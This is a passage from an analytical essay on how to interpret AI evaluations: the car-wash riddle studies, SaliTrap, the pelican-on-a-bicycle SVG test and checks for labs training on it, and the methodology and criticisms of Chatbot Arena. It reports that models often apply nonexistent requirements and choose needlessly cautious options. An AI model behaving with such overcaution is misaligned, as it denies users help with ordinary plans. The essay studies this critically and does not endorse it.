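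Wunderlich also wanted to know whether people would do better, so the data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", fewer than he had expected. The format probably explains part of the shortfall. People saw two buttons with no further context, and could not ask what the trip was for or say that the question was odd. Some may have tapped a button without thinking. The 71.5% is therefore a fair comparison for a model given the same forced choice, but a poor estimate of how many adults would leave the car at home.

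The post claims that people did better than "48 out of 53 models", but its own table gives 46, because seven models were right at least eight times out of ten. The 48 seems to include every model without a perfect score.

### What ten tries can show

A language model usually generates its words with some randomness, so one answer is like one toss of a loaded coin. We want to know how likely the model is to give each answer.

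Perplexity's Sonar answered the riddle correctly on the single try but incorrectly in all ten repeats. Its one correct answer hardly showed understanding, since it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the repeats it gave the same argument but concluded "walk". Zhipu's GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single try but right in six of the ten repeats, so anyone who tried each model once would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

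Wunderlich's table of repeated tries adds up to 106 right answers out of 530, or 20%, about the same as the 21% on the single try. He wrote that the results got worse with repetition, but only the standard became stricter.

Ten tries still leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual way to express it is a 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates that the result doesn't rule out by a conventional standard. For a perfect score, the bottom of the range is the rate at which ten right answers in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

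> 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025

A model that is wrong nearly a third of the time could therefore get ten out of ten with some luck. The same method gives these intervals for other scores:

| Right answers out of ten | True success rates in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 0 | 0% to 31% |

GLM-5 scored eight and GPT-5 scored seven, which is no real evidence that GLM-5 is better or that either differs from the average person. Testing many models also makes lucky streaks more likely. A model with a true rate of 80% has an 11% chance of a perfect ten, so among 53 models, one or two such scores could easily overstate the model's true rate. To show that a model's true rate is above 95%, a tester would need 72 right answers in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to that exact question, since repeating one riddle doesn't show how a model handles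 others.

### Changing the prompt

Jo had built software that coaches people during job interviews, and noticed that it answered "drive" when chatbots on their own answered "walk". To find out which part of the software's instructions made the difference, Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six conditions:

| What Jo added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
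|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 |
| The role, and an instruction to state the situation, task, action and result in that order | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 |
| All of these, and further background notes | 20 |

The instruction contained no information about cars, yet it helped far more than the facts did. Jo attributes this to the way a model continues from its own earlier words. After a sentence about moving the car, "drive" is the obvious continuation. In all 17 successes with the instruction but no added facts, the model had described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there.

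The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same short instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. But when Jo put the four steps inside the coaching software's full prompt of more than 60 lines, the same model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames other lines in that prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", for making the model answer before reasoning. In one run it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. People who use AI inside a company's product usually can't see the long prompt around their question, so they can't tell when it has caused a wrong answer.

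Jo never tested a question where "walk" is the right answer, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the errand rather than from a general shift towards answering "drive".

### Changing the distance and the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that "drive" is ambiguous evidence, because a model might say it after noticing that the car must be there or because driving is its usual answer to such questions. To distinguish these explanations, they also asked questions in which the hidden requirement doesn't apply, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card.

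Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models. Because the parameters of such models are public, researchers can calculate the exact probability of each answer instead of collecting samples. The score was the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so it is positive when the model favours walking. They calculated it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and for a coffee shop.

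For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows, since it makes sense to walk to a nearby café and drive to a remote one. For the car wash, it should stay below zero and not change with distance, because driving is always right. None of the models behaved like this. Their car wash curves had much the same shape as their coffee curves, but were shifted towards "drive" by a roughly constant amount. The models took the errand into account, but weighed it against the distance when the errand alone should have determined the answer. Six of the seven favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

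The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only slightly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift in preference was enough to make it choose driving. In Opper's test the same model was right once in ten tries, so whether it can solve the riddle depends on how someone asks.

Li and colleagues also removed or replaced either the distance or the goal in the question. Changing the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the goal had smaller effects that didn't always go in the same direction. The effect of distance was 1.2 to 38 times that of the goal, depending on the replacement text, so Li and colleagues treat this comparison as qualitative only.

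They then wrote 100 everyday scenarios in pairs, with a small edit that reversed the right answer, and tested ten models on them, including much stronger ones. All ten applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, but it chose the cautious option 18% of the time when there was no need for it, compared with 10% for human raters.

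The models still had the most trouble with requirements like the car wash one, where some object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly in 73% of these cases on average, and GPT-5.4 did so in only 47%. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. Human raters chose correctly 96% of the time across all the scenarios with a real requirement, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

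The pairs are also a harder test for prompts meant to fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models. One of the prompts, much like Jo's, asked the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a reliable improvement, of about four percentage points. Strong models already noticed most real requirements, but they often invented others, and the prompts mostly didn't help with that.

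### SaliTrap

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a much larger test based on the same idea. It has 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. To succeed, a model has to point out the problem and not go along with the plan.

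Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. Eight models avoided it in less than 30%. The models did worse the more numbers a request contained.

These rates don't show how often AI makes such mistakes in daily life, because Wu and colleagues chose hard items. They tested each draft on a strong model and kept natural-sounding ones that it failed. If the model spotted the trap in a natural-sounding draft, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. Bowman's warning about tests built from a model's failures applies here, and Wu and colleagues say that SaliTrap exposes weaknesses but doesn't estimate how common they are. Comparisons between models are more useful. Claude rose from 44.5% with Opus 4.6 to 54.8% with Opus 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% with GPT-5.4 to 45.5% with GPT-5.5.

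In between 13% and 44% of replies, depending on the model, the model noticed the trap and helped with the plan anyway. For four models, the researchers asked again about every such case, either revealing the trap or asking a plain question about the relevant fact without the task. More than 90% of the answers were then correct. They concluded that the models have the necessary common sense and that the misleading framing suppresses it.

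The conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, which covered only cases where the model had already shown that it knew something was wrong. In another 29% to 60% of replies, depending on the model, it did the task without mentioning the problem, and the researchers didn't ask again about those. Revealing the trap comes close to giving the answer away, so the plain factual question is the better evidence. The researchers also found that a short instruction to check feasibility first raises scores considerably, but every plan in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that became suspicious of everything would score well.

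### Missing common sense or poor elicitation

Sceptics and defenders can each find support in these studies, but their readings of the riddle make different predictions.

If models lack common sense and merely associate short distances with walking, then training them on the famous riddle should teach them to solve it but not others of the same kind. General advice on how to think should help little, because it can't supply missing knowledge. Newer models should also keep scoring low on new riddles.

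If the problem is elicitation, general advice should help a lot, and a model should be able to state the missing fact when asked directly. Scores should also rise on all riddles of this kind, including unpublished ones, as developers train models to reason better by default.

Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the failures in Jo's first experiment, since an instruction that didn't mention cars raised the score from 0 to 17 out of 20. But the weakness clearly extends beyond one viral question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers of 20 kinds. Brainteasers with the same hidden requirement as the car wash question (for example, whether to walk or sail to a dock to get a boat repaired) were one of the two hardest kinds, with 40% right on average. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, had said that the models failing the car wash question were typically small or had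 "thinking" switched off. On Tang's brainteasers, however, letting a model reason at length before answering added only about three percentage points overall.

Scores did rise between model generations, though, from 39.7% correct on Tang's brainteasers for GPT-4o to 70.7% for GPT-5.4. These results call for some caution, because Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 replies per model for 100 questions, which works out to only three runs each. The study also had no formal human comparison.

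The elicitation reading fits this evidence better, but Li and colleagues' curves suggest that both sides oversimplify. The models' knowledge that a car wash needs a car did affect their answers, but not enough. Developers can probably train models to give such knowledge more weight more easily than they could add a missing ability. An elicitation failure can still do harm, though, because a user who knows which hint to give has usually seen the answer already, and an AI that works for hours without supervision has nobody to give it hints.

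### Newer models

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said the riddle no longer worked because models had learned it from Reddit. Newer models still get it wrong sometimes. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll that puts the question to several models, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended walking. In two other polls by Opper, it said the car had to be at the car wash. GPT-5.5 chose walking in one of these, but driving when Opper made the distance 100 metres and named driving first. These single answers can't show whether either model is better than its predecessors, but they show that neither had simply memorised the solution. None of the studies includes GPT-6 Astra. Even if it answers "drive" every time, that would be weak evidence of progress, because the riddle and its solution are now all over the internet. New pairs of questions like Li and colleagues' would be a better test.

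Opper's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much one "walk" should change someone's mind about transformative AI. In February 2026 some models could solve the riddle reliably, yet about 80% of all answers were wrong. Suppose, then, that a user who doesn't know which model they have sees "walk" with probability 0.8 if the best models can handle such questions and with certainty if they can't. Keep the earlier assumption that the best models can do so with probability 0.9 if transformative AI is near and 0.6 if it is far:

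> probability of "walk" if near = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82
>
> probability of "walk" if far = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88

The likelihood ratio is 0.93, which lowers a 30% probability of "near" to about 28.5%. Someone who has read Opper's results should hardly change their mind, because they already know that most models fail and a few don't.

GPT-5.4's result of 47% on new questions of this type is more informative because it comes from testing a strong model on many scenarios. It is evidence mainly against AI taking over most people's jobs soon, since office work and errands are full of unstated requirements. It is weaker evidence against the coding-first route to automated research, where automatic tests catch many such mistakes.

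## The pelican on a bicycle

Writing new riddles prevents models from having seen the answers, but it also makes this year's models hard to compare with last year's. Simon Willison has instead used the same test since October 2024. Whenever a notable language model comes out, he prompts it with "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file is text that lists shapes and their positions, such as a circle of radius 70 centred 250 units from the left edge and 400 from the top, which a web browser then draws.

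### What the drawing requires

Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, said he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure there were no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles online for models to learn from. He ran it on 16 models. In a June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he said that text models shouldn't be able to draw anything, but they can write code. Bicycles are hard to draw because most people can't remember how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw, and they are the wrong shape for riding a bicycle.

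The model also has to work out where everything goes without seeing the picture. In code from Gemini 2.5 Flash that Willison published in April 2025, the wheels have a radius of 70 and their centres are 400 units down, while the ground is a line 480 units down. The wheels reach down only to 470, so the bicycle hovers slightly. Placing the legs, pedals and handlebars requires similar calculations.

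Models do seem to connect such code with what it depicts. Researchers whom Willison quotes studied a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent concepts. They found that features for "bike", "wheels" and "feet" became active on the matching parts of the code for a pelican drawing.

Because the prompt never changes, people can compare the drawings over time, which they can't do with a riddle tried only once. The drawings can also show gradual change, since a frame may improve while the legs stay wrong. In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for a bird. In November 2025, Willison's favourite was by GPT-5, with a correct frame and a pelican clearly pedalling, although he still called the best models' results "laughably awful". Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew one that he thought someone could use as an illustration.

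The drawings improved again with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) preferred Astra's drawing at the lowest reasoning setting to every drawing by GPT-5.6 Sol. But below its highest setting, Astra still didn't reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the frame.

### How well pelicans tracked general quality

Willison started the test as a joke about how hard it is to compare models, and was surprised to find that better models generally drew better pelicans. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (July 2026) wrote that this correlation had held for about a year but was now "mostly severed". This was his impression, and he gave no figure.

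Much of the early correlation probably arose because models got better at almost everything between late 2024 and late 2025. In any mixture of old and new models, those that drew better would usually also have coded better. The test could still be a poor guide to choosing between two models from the same month. In November 2025, for example, when the model considered best changed five times, Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican, while most practitioners preferred Claude Opus 4.5.

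The clearest break between pelican quality and model quality came on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba and Anthropic both released models. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, Willison (2026) preferred the drawing from a 21-gigabyte version of Alibaba's model, running on his own computer, to the one from Anthropic's latest flagship. Opus got the bicycle frame wrong, and got it wrong in a different way at its maximum thinking setting. Willison very much doubted that the small Qwen model was more powerful or useful than Opus. By July, he thought the Chinese model GLM-5.2 also drew better pelicans than Claude Fable 5, though he didn't consider it as good a model. Two versions later, GLM-5.4 drew a pelican that he called "not great", on a bicycle that looked as if it wouldn't steer.

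Willison did compute one ranking, for his 2025 talk. He showed GPT-4.1 mini 500 pairs from his set of about 30 pelicans and asked it to choose the better drawing in each. He then turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and give more credit for beating a highly rated opponent. The judging cost 18 cents. Google's Gemini Pro models did well.

With 500 pairs, each drawing took part in about 33 comparisons, which is enough to separate good drawings from bad ones if the judge is sound. But a model may draw a good pelican on one attempt and a bad one on the next, and further comparisons of the same picture can't correct for that. The ranking was also only of pelicans. To find out how closely it tracked general ability, someone would have to compare it with scores on other tasks. (Chatbot Arena also ranks models by pairwise choices, but it uses people's votes on their own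 questions.)

Google's Gemini 4 models allow a very small comparison of this kind. In November 2026 Google published their scores on an index by Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks into one number. Neon scored 61, Carbon 60 and Hydrogen 54. Willison ranked Carbon's pelican first, Neon's second and Hydrogen's third. His ranking matched the index on the weakest model but reversed the top two, which were only one point apart.

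Even Hydrogen's result depended on its reasoning setting. When Willison raised it from "high" to "xhigh", the model used about six times as many tokens and drew a pelican that could compete with Neon's. More reasoning doesn't always help. At its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.2, which then led the Artificial Analysis index, used 128,000 tokens thinking and ran out of tokens before it had drawn anything.

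### Whether laboratories train for it

The test became famous, and AI companies noticed. Google briefly showed an animated pelican on a bicycle in a keynote in May 2025. In February 2026 Google's Jeff Dean posted a video that also included a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. A company that wanted to impress Willison's readers could train its model on this one drawing, which would then indicate little about the model's other abilities.

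In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that a company that did so would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for various other creatures on other vehicles, and notably worse results would expose the training. He added that if companies were training for his test, it clearly wasn't working. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had denied any such training outright.

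When Qwen beat Opus, Willison became slightly suspicious and tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle. He again preferred Qwen's drawing, partly because its code contained the comment "Sunglasses on flamingo!" This is some evidence that Qwen wasn't trained on the exact pelican prompt, but the two prompts are similar, and Willison judged one picture from each model by taste. A proper check needs many combinations of animals and vehicles, and should account for some being harder to draw than others.

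### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran that check in July 2026 for about $80. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models, each from a different company, drew all 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

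The pelicans on bicycles were not especially good, ranking 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. As Castillo recognised, these results do not settle whether companies trained their models on pelicans, because a model trained on them could still draw them worse than cats.

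He therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the seven models average 3.2 on the pelican on a bicycle, and one of them usually scores 0.4 above average across all combinations. We would expect it to score 3.6 on this one. If it scores 4.1, the extra 0.5 may come partly from a general skill with pelicans, which would also show in its pelicans on boats and skateboards, and partly from a skill with bicycles. Whatever remains is a boost on the exact combination, which is what narrow training should produce.

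Castillo estimated these three effects for each model, 21 in all. The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and the bicycle effects from −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). GLM-5.2 had the largest boost on the exact combination, +0.35, but chance could easily produce an effect that large (p = 0.12). Only Gemini's bicycle effect was statistically significant (p < 0.05), and with 21 tests we should expect about one such result by chance.

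Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other combination. This may not be a sign of memorisation, because 78% of all pelicans, 81% of all animals on bicycles and 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters also faced right.

In a post also called *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) praised the experiment and admitted that his own checks with other animals had been random and much less careful.

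### What the experiment could have missed

Castillo's 95% intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average. These are presumably the intervals for the exact combination of pelican and bicycle, which each model drew only three times, since his p-values imply much narrower intervals for the bicycle effects. With intervals this wide, a true boost of 0.6 points would reach significance only about half the time, and a boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points to have an 80% chance. Since the score averages three ratings, 0.6 points is equivalent to almost two points on one of them. A company could therefore have trained its model to draw a noticeably better bicycle when the rider is a pelican without Castillo detecting it.

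The scores also depend on a single AI judge. Castillo did little to check its ratings against human opinion, and he didn't test whether it would give the same drawing the same rating twice. Random errors by the judge would make a real boost harder to find. Favouritism is less of a problem, even though the judge is from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. A preference for Terra's style would raise its scores on all 48 combinations, and the regression would count that as general skill.

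A more serious problem is that the regression compares each model with the average of the seven. If all seven companies had trained on pelicans riding bicycles, the average of 3.2 in the example would already include the benefit, and no model would stand out. The low ranking of 42nd makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody knows where the combination would rank without such training. Giving the same 48 prompts to models from before October 2024 would help. If the pelican on a bicycle had climbed well up the ranking since then, that would be suspicious.

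The experiment also couldn't detect a company that trained its model on SVG drawings in general, or on all sorts of animals in vehicles, because every combination would improve together. Castillo finds this kind of training more plausible, and says that Google does it openly. Willison says that Google is the only company he knows to have invested in SVG specifically. Such training isn't cheating, and it really does improve the drawings. But a better pelican may then show only that a company decided to work on drawings, and Willison's plan to catch cheats by testing other animals can't reveal whether the model's general ability has improved too. Auditors of formal benchmarks face a similar difficulty with contamination.

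### A ranking without a scale

The test can rank models by how well they draw this kind of picture, provided that each makes several drawings and the judge is reliable. It can also show large differences between generations of one company's models, as it did between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison still finds it useful for that and for roughly estimating what a model costs to run. He advises against using pelicans to compare different companies' models, mainly because the prompt doesn't test what now matters most, reliable tool use over a long task.

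Even a perfect ranking of pelicans would not show how far away transformative AI is. Suppose the average rating had risen from 2 to 4 in two years. If that trend continued, models would reach the maximum of 5 a year later and draw excellent pelicans. But no rating corresponds to the ability to do a scientist's work or most people's jobs. Although the 21-gigabyte Qwen model was ahead of Opus on this scale, nobody would have expected it to automate research first.

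An excellent pelican drawing is therefore almost as likely if transformative AI is far off as if it is near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The steep improvement since 2024 is slightly better evidence, because it would have been less likely if language models had stopped improving. But many other observations already rule that out, and we can't tell from the drawings whether they reflect general progress or a company's special effort on SVG.

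By November 2026 Gemini's pelicans had been great for some time, and Willison had added a harder prompt, for an animation of the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York. He thought Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did this better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The new prompt leaves more room for improvement, but he has no 2024 results for comparison. As with the pelicans, it would also be hard to say how good the animation must be to indicate that transformative AI is five years away.

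## Chatbot Arena: pooling millions of quick comparisons

Willison judges his pelicans alone, with one prompt and his own taste, whereas Chatbot Arena collects quick judgements from a very large number of people, who choose their own prompts. The website began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in April 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. It is now a business, and in June it reported more than 10 million monthly users and an annualised run rate of $100 million (Arena, 2026).

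### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is difficult to get a large crowd to apply the same marking scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

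To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each AI model gets a rating, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. The site uses the same scale as chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

> probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400)), where lead = A's rating − B's rating

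If A leads by 100 points, this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / 1.56 ≈ 0.64, so voters prefer A's answer about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. With a 10-point lead, they prefer it only 51.4% of the time.

The software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. This lets it rank two models that voters have never compared directly. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A should lead C by 200 points and win about 76% of votes against it. The prediction can fail if, for example, A is strong at programming and C at poetry, because a single number can't represent different strengths.

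### What a crowd corrects

Pooling votes removes most of the luck involved in a single comparison. If A's true win rate is 64%, a person who compares the two models once has a 36% chance of preferring the weaker one. With 1,000 votes, A's share will usually fall between 61% and 67%, which corresponds to a lead of 78 to 123 points.

Hiding the models' names also stops people from voting for a brand. Some users try to get around this by asking the models who made them, so the site discards those conversations. Such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

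The crowd's prompts are also far more varied than any one person's. The first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 users writing in more than 100 languages. But most of the tasks were short, with prompts averaging 95 tokens (roughly a paragraph) and conversations averaging 1.3 turns. A model's ability to work for hours without losing track of a project hardly affects these votes.

Voters also don't have to check whether an answer is true. Surge AI went through 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer had made up a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it has an interest in criticising amateur ones, and some of the disagreement may be about taste. Chiang and colleagues had found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts. But picking the better of two fluent, plausible answers is harder than rejecting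 an obviously bad one, so agreement may well have fallen as models improved. According to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, Arena added a separate factuality measure in 2026, which extracts claims from the answers and verifies them.

### Length, formatting and personality

In April 2025 Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Chatbot Arena. Surge AI reports that when someone asked the model what time it was, it avoided the question with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They changed their policies and promised to add the publicly downloadable version of Maverick.

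Arena corrects for style by adding terms for differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. To use invented numbers, suppose that A leads B by 100 points, but its answers are usually twice as long. If votes across all the models show that doubling an answer's length adds 60 points, A's corrected lead is 40 points, and it should win about 56% of votes when the answers are equally long. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two biases in a new source of votes. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

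The correction can remove some real quality, since a longer answer may be longer because it contains more useful information. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 the site's operators noticed that this effect differed between web search and ordinary chat, and they went back to the uncorrected formula for the search ranking.

Charm is also much harder to measure than the number of words or bullet points. In *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast of AI progress, Ruthenis (2025) argued that developers can easily make a model feel smarter by giving it a better personality. He guessed that this mostly explained why people loved an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he thought an upgrade to GPT-4o had the same effect. His third example was his own reaction to Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports. Its summaries at first seemed dense with information, but he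 later decided that most of it was "just AI slop underneath".

Ruthenis offered the first two examples as impressions, and an upgrade can change a model's ability as well as its manner. But the mechanism is plausible, and it can also make people underestimate a model. Goedecke recalls in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that the mood was very negative when GPT-5 came out, yet three months later he considered it a very strong model for long programming tasks. Arena could measure how much personality alone affects ratings by entering one model twice, instructed to be warm in one version and dry in the other, and comparing the two scores.

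### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary models.

The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best score can make a model look better than it is. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 10 points either way, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, through luck alone.

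New votes after the release can correct for that luck, and since September 2025 the site has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. But if the 27 versions differ in tone, the company also learns which tone voters like. New votes don't correct for that advantage, because the winner will keep getting more votes without being more capable.

Companies also gain from the prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows that a company can improve its results on prompts like Arena's by training on Arena's data, but it doesn't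 show that the model got better at anything else.

The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. If old models disappear while users' prompts change, the formula has to compare models that faced different questions, which can make the ranking unreliable. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site:

- publish every score permanently, including those from private tests
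- limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time
- retire equal shares of proprietary and open models
- choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking
- list every model it removes

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers and said the site planned improvements, but disputed some of their claims. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users prefer good answers. That policy is sensible for a free chat service, but it gives a company with several leading models more data, which can help the company keep its lead. Arena also sells evaluations to AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

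### The ranking in November 2026

Arena (2026) presents its main text ranking as an answer to the question of which model is best at "everyday chat". On 22 November it covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. A week later, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the rankings, gave these top fives, with margins of error:

| Place | Everyday chat | Web development |
|---|---|---|
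| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 ± 10 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,822 ± 15 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,520 ± 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,820 ± 11 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon, 1,512 ± 8 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,773 ± 9 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder, 1,512 ± 6 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,769 ± 15 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,507 ± 6 | Gemini 4 Neon, 1,765 ± 14 |

The two columns come from separate sets of votes, so a rating in one says nothing about a rating in the other.

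In everyday chat, the first and tenth models were only 26 points apart, so voters would prefer the first about 54% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the ranking in February, was still seventh, one point ahead of Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 led the web development ranking, where Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten, so someone who looked only at the chat ranking could miss nine months of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI had four models in the web development top ten and none in the chat top ten.

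Easy prompts probably explain part of this. In November 2025 Arena classified only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level. Suppose that a new model wins 90% of votes on those prompts and 50% on all the rest, because both models already answer them well. Its overall share is then:

> 0.055 × 0.9 + 0.945 × 0.5 = 0.522

That is a lead of about 15 points, but on expert prompts alone it would be about 380. A large advance in difficult work can therefore look tiny in the overall ranking.

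Voters' own limits could have a similar effect. Goedecke compares this to watching chess engines improve. He would have lost to engines from the early 1980s, so without an objective measure of their strength, progress would have seemed to him to stop there, even though engines continued to improve enormously. Similarly, a voter who can't follow either of two proofs will have to choose between them by how clear or confident they sound.

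### Ratings have no fixed level

Even if every voter judged perfectly, the ratings would not show how capable the best model is. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave its predictions unchanged. In one version of the ranking from autumn 2026, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,506 and a small January 2025 model from the French company Mistral a rating of 1,274. From that difference, the formula predicts that voters will prefer Claude's answer about 79% of the time. That could be true if neither model could do any of a scientist's work, or if Claude could do all of it.

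Users' standards for clicking "both are bad" also change over time, so even these votes are not an absolute measure of quality. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes for one answer or the other, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, so people still agreed about which answer was better even as they grew less satisfied with both.

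The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. Harder questions could explain some of this, and the researchers could not read the prompts to check. But the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on prompts that the site's data classed as easy. The finding about individual voters is a little less certain, because the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

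Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 should have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, because rising standards had cancelled out the improvement. People would probably complain that a chatbot had become stupider even if it hadn't changed, which is a good reason to distrust this common complaint.

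Arena could give its ratings a human reference point by including answers from human experts among the anonymous ones. We would then know whether voters prefer the best model's answers to a doctor's or a programmer's, and by how much. But voters would still be comparing short answers, and they may not be able to tell which is correct, so the results would not show whether the model could do the doctor's or the programmer's job.

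## METR's trial of developers: felt and measured speed

In 2025 METR, which also measures the length of task that AI can complete, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI was saving them time when, on average, it slowed them down. Programmers who use AI at work can still judge it much better than visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compare short answers that they often can't check. The programmers spend hours with AI on tasks they understand and find out whether the code runs. Cotra gave some weight to the experience of friends who used coding agents in this way.

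### How the trial worked

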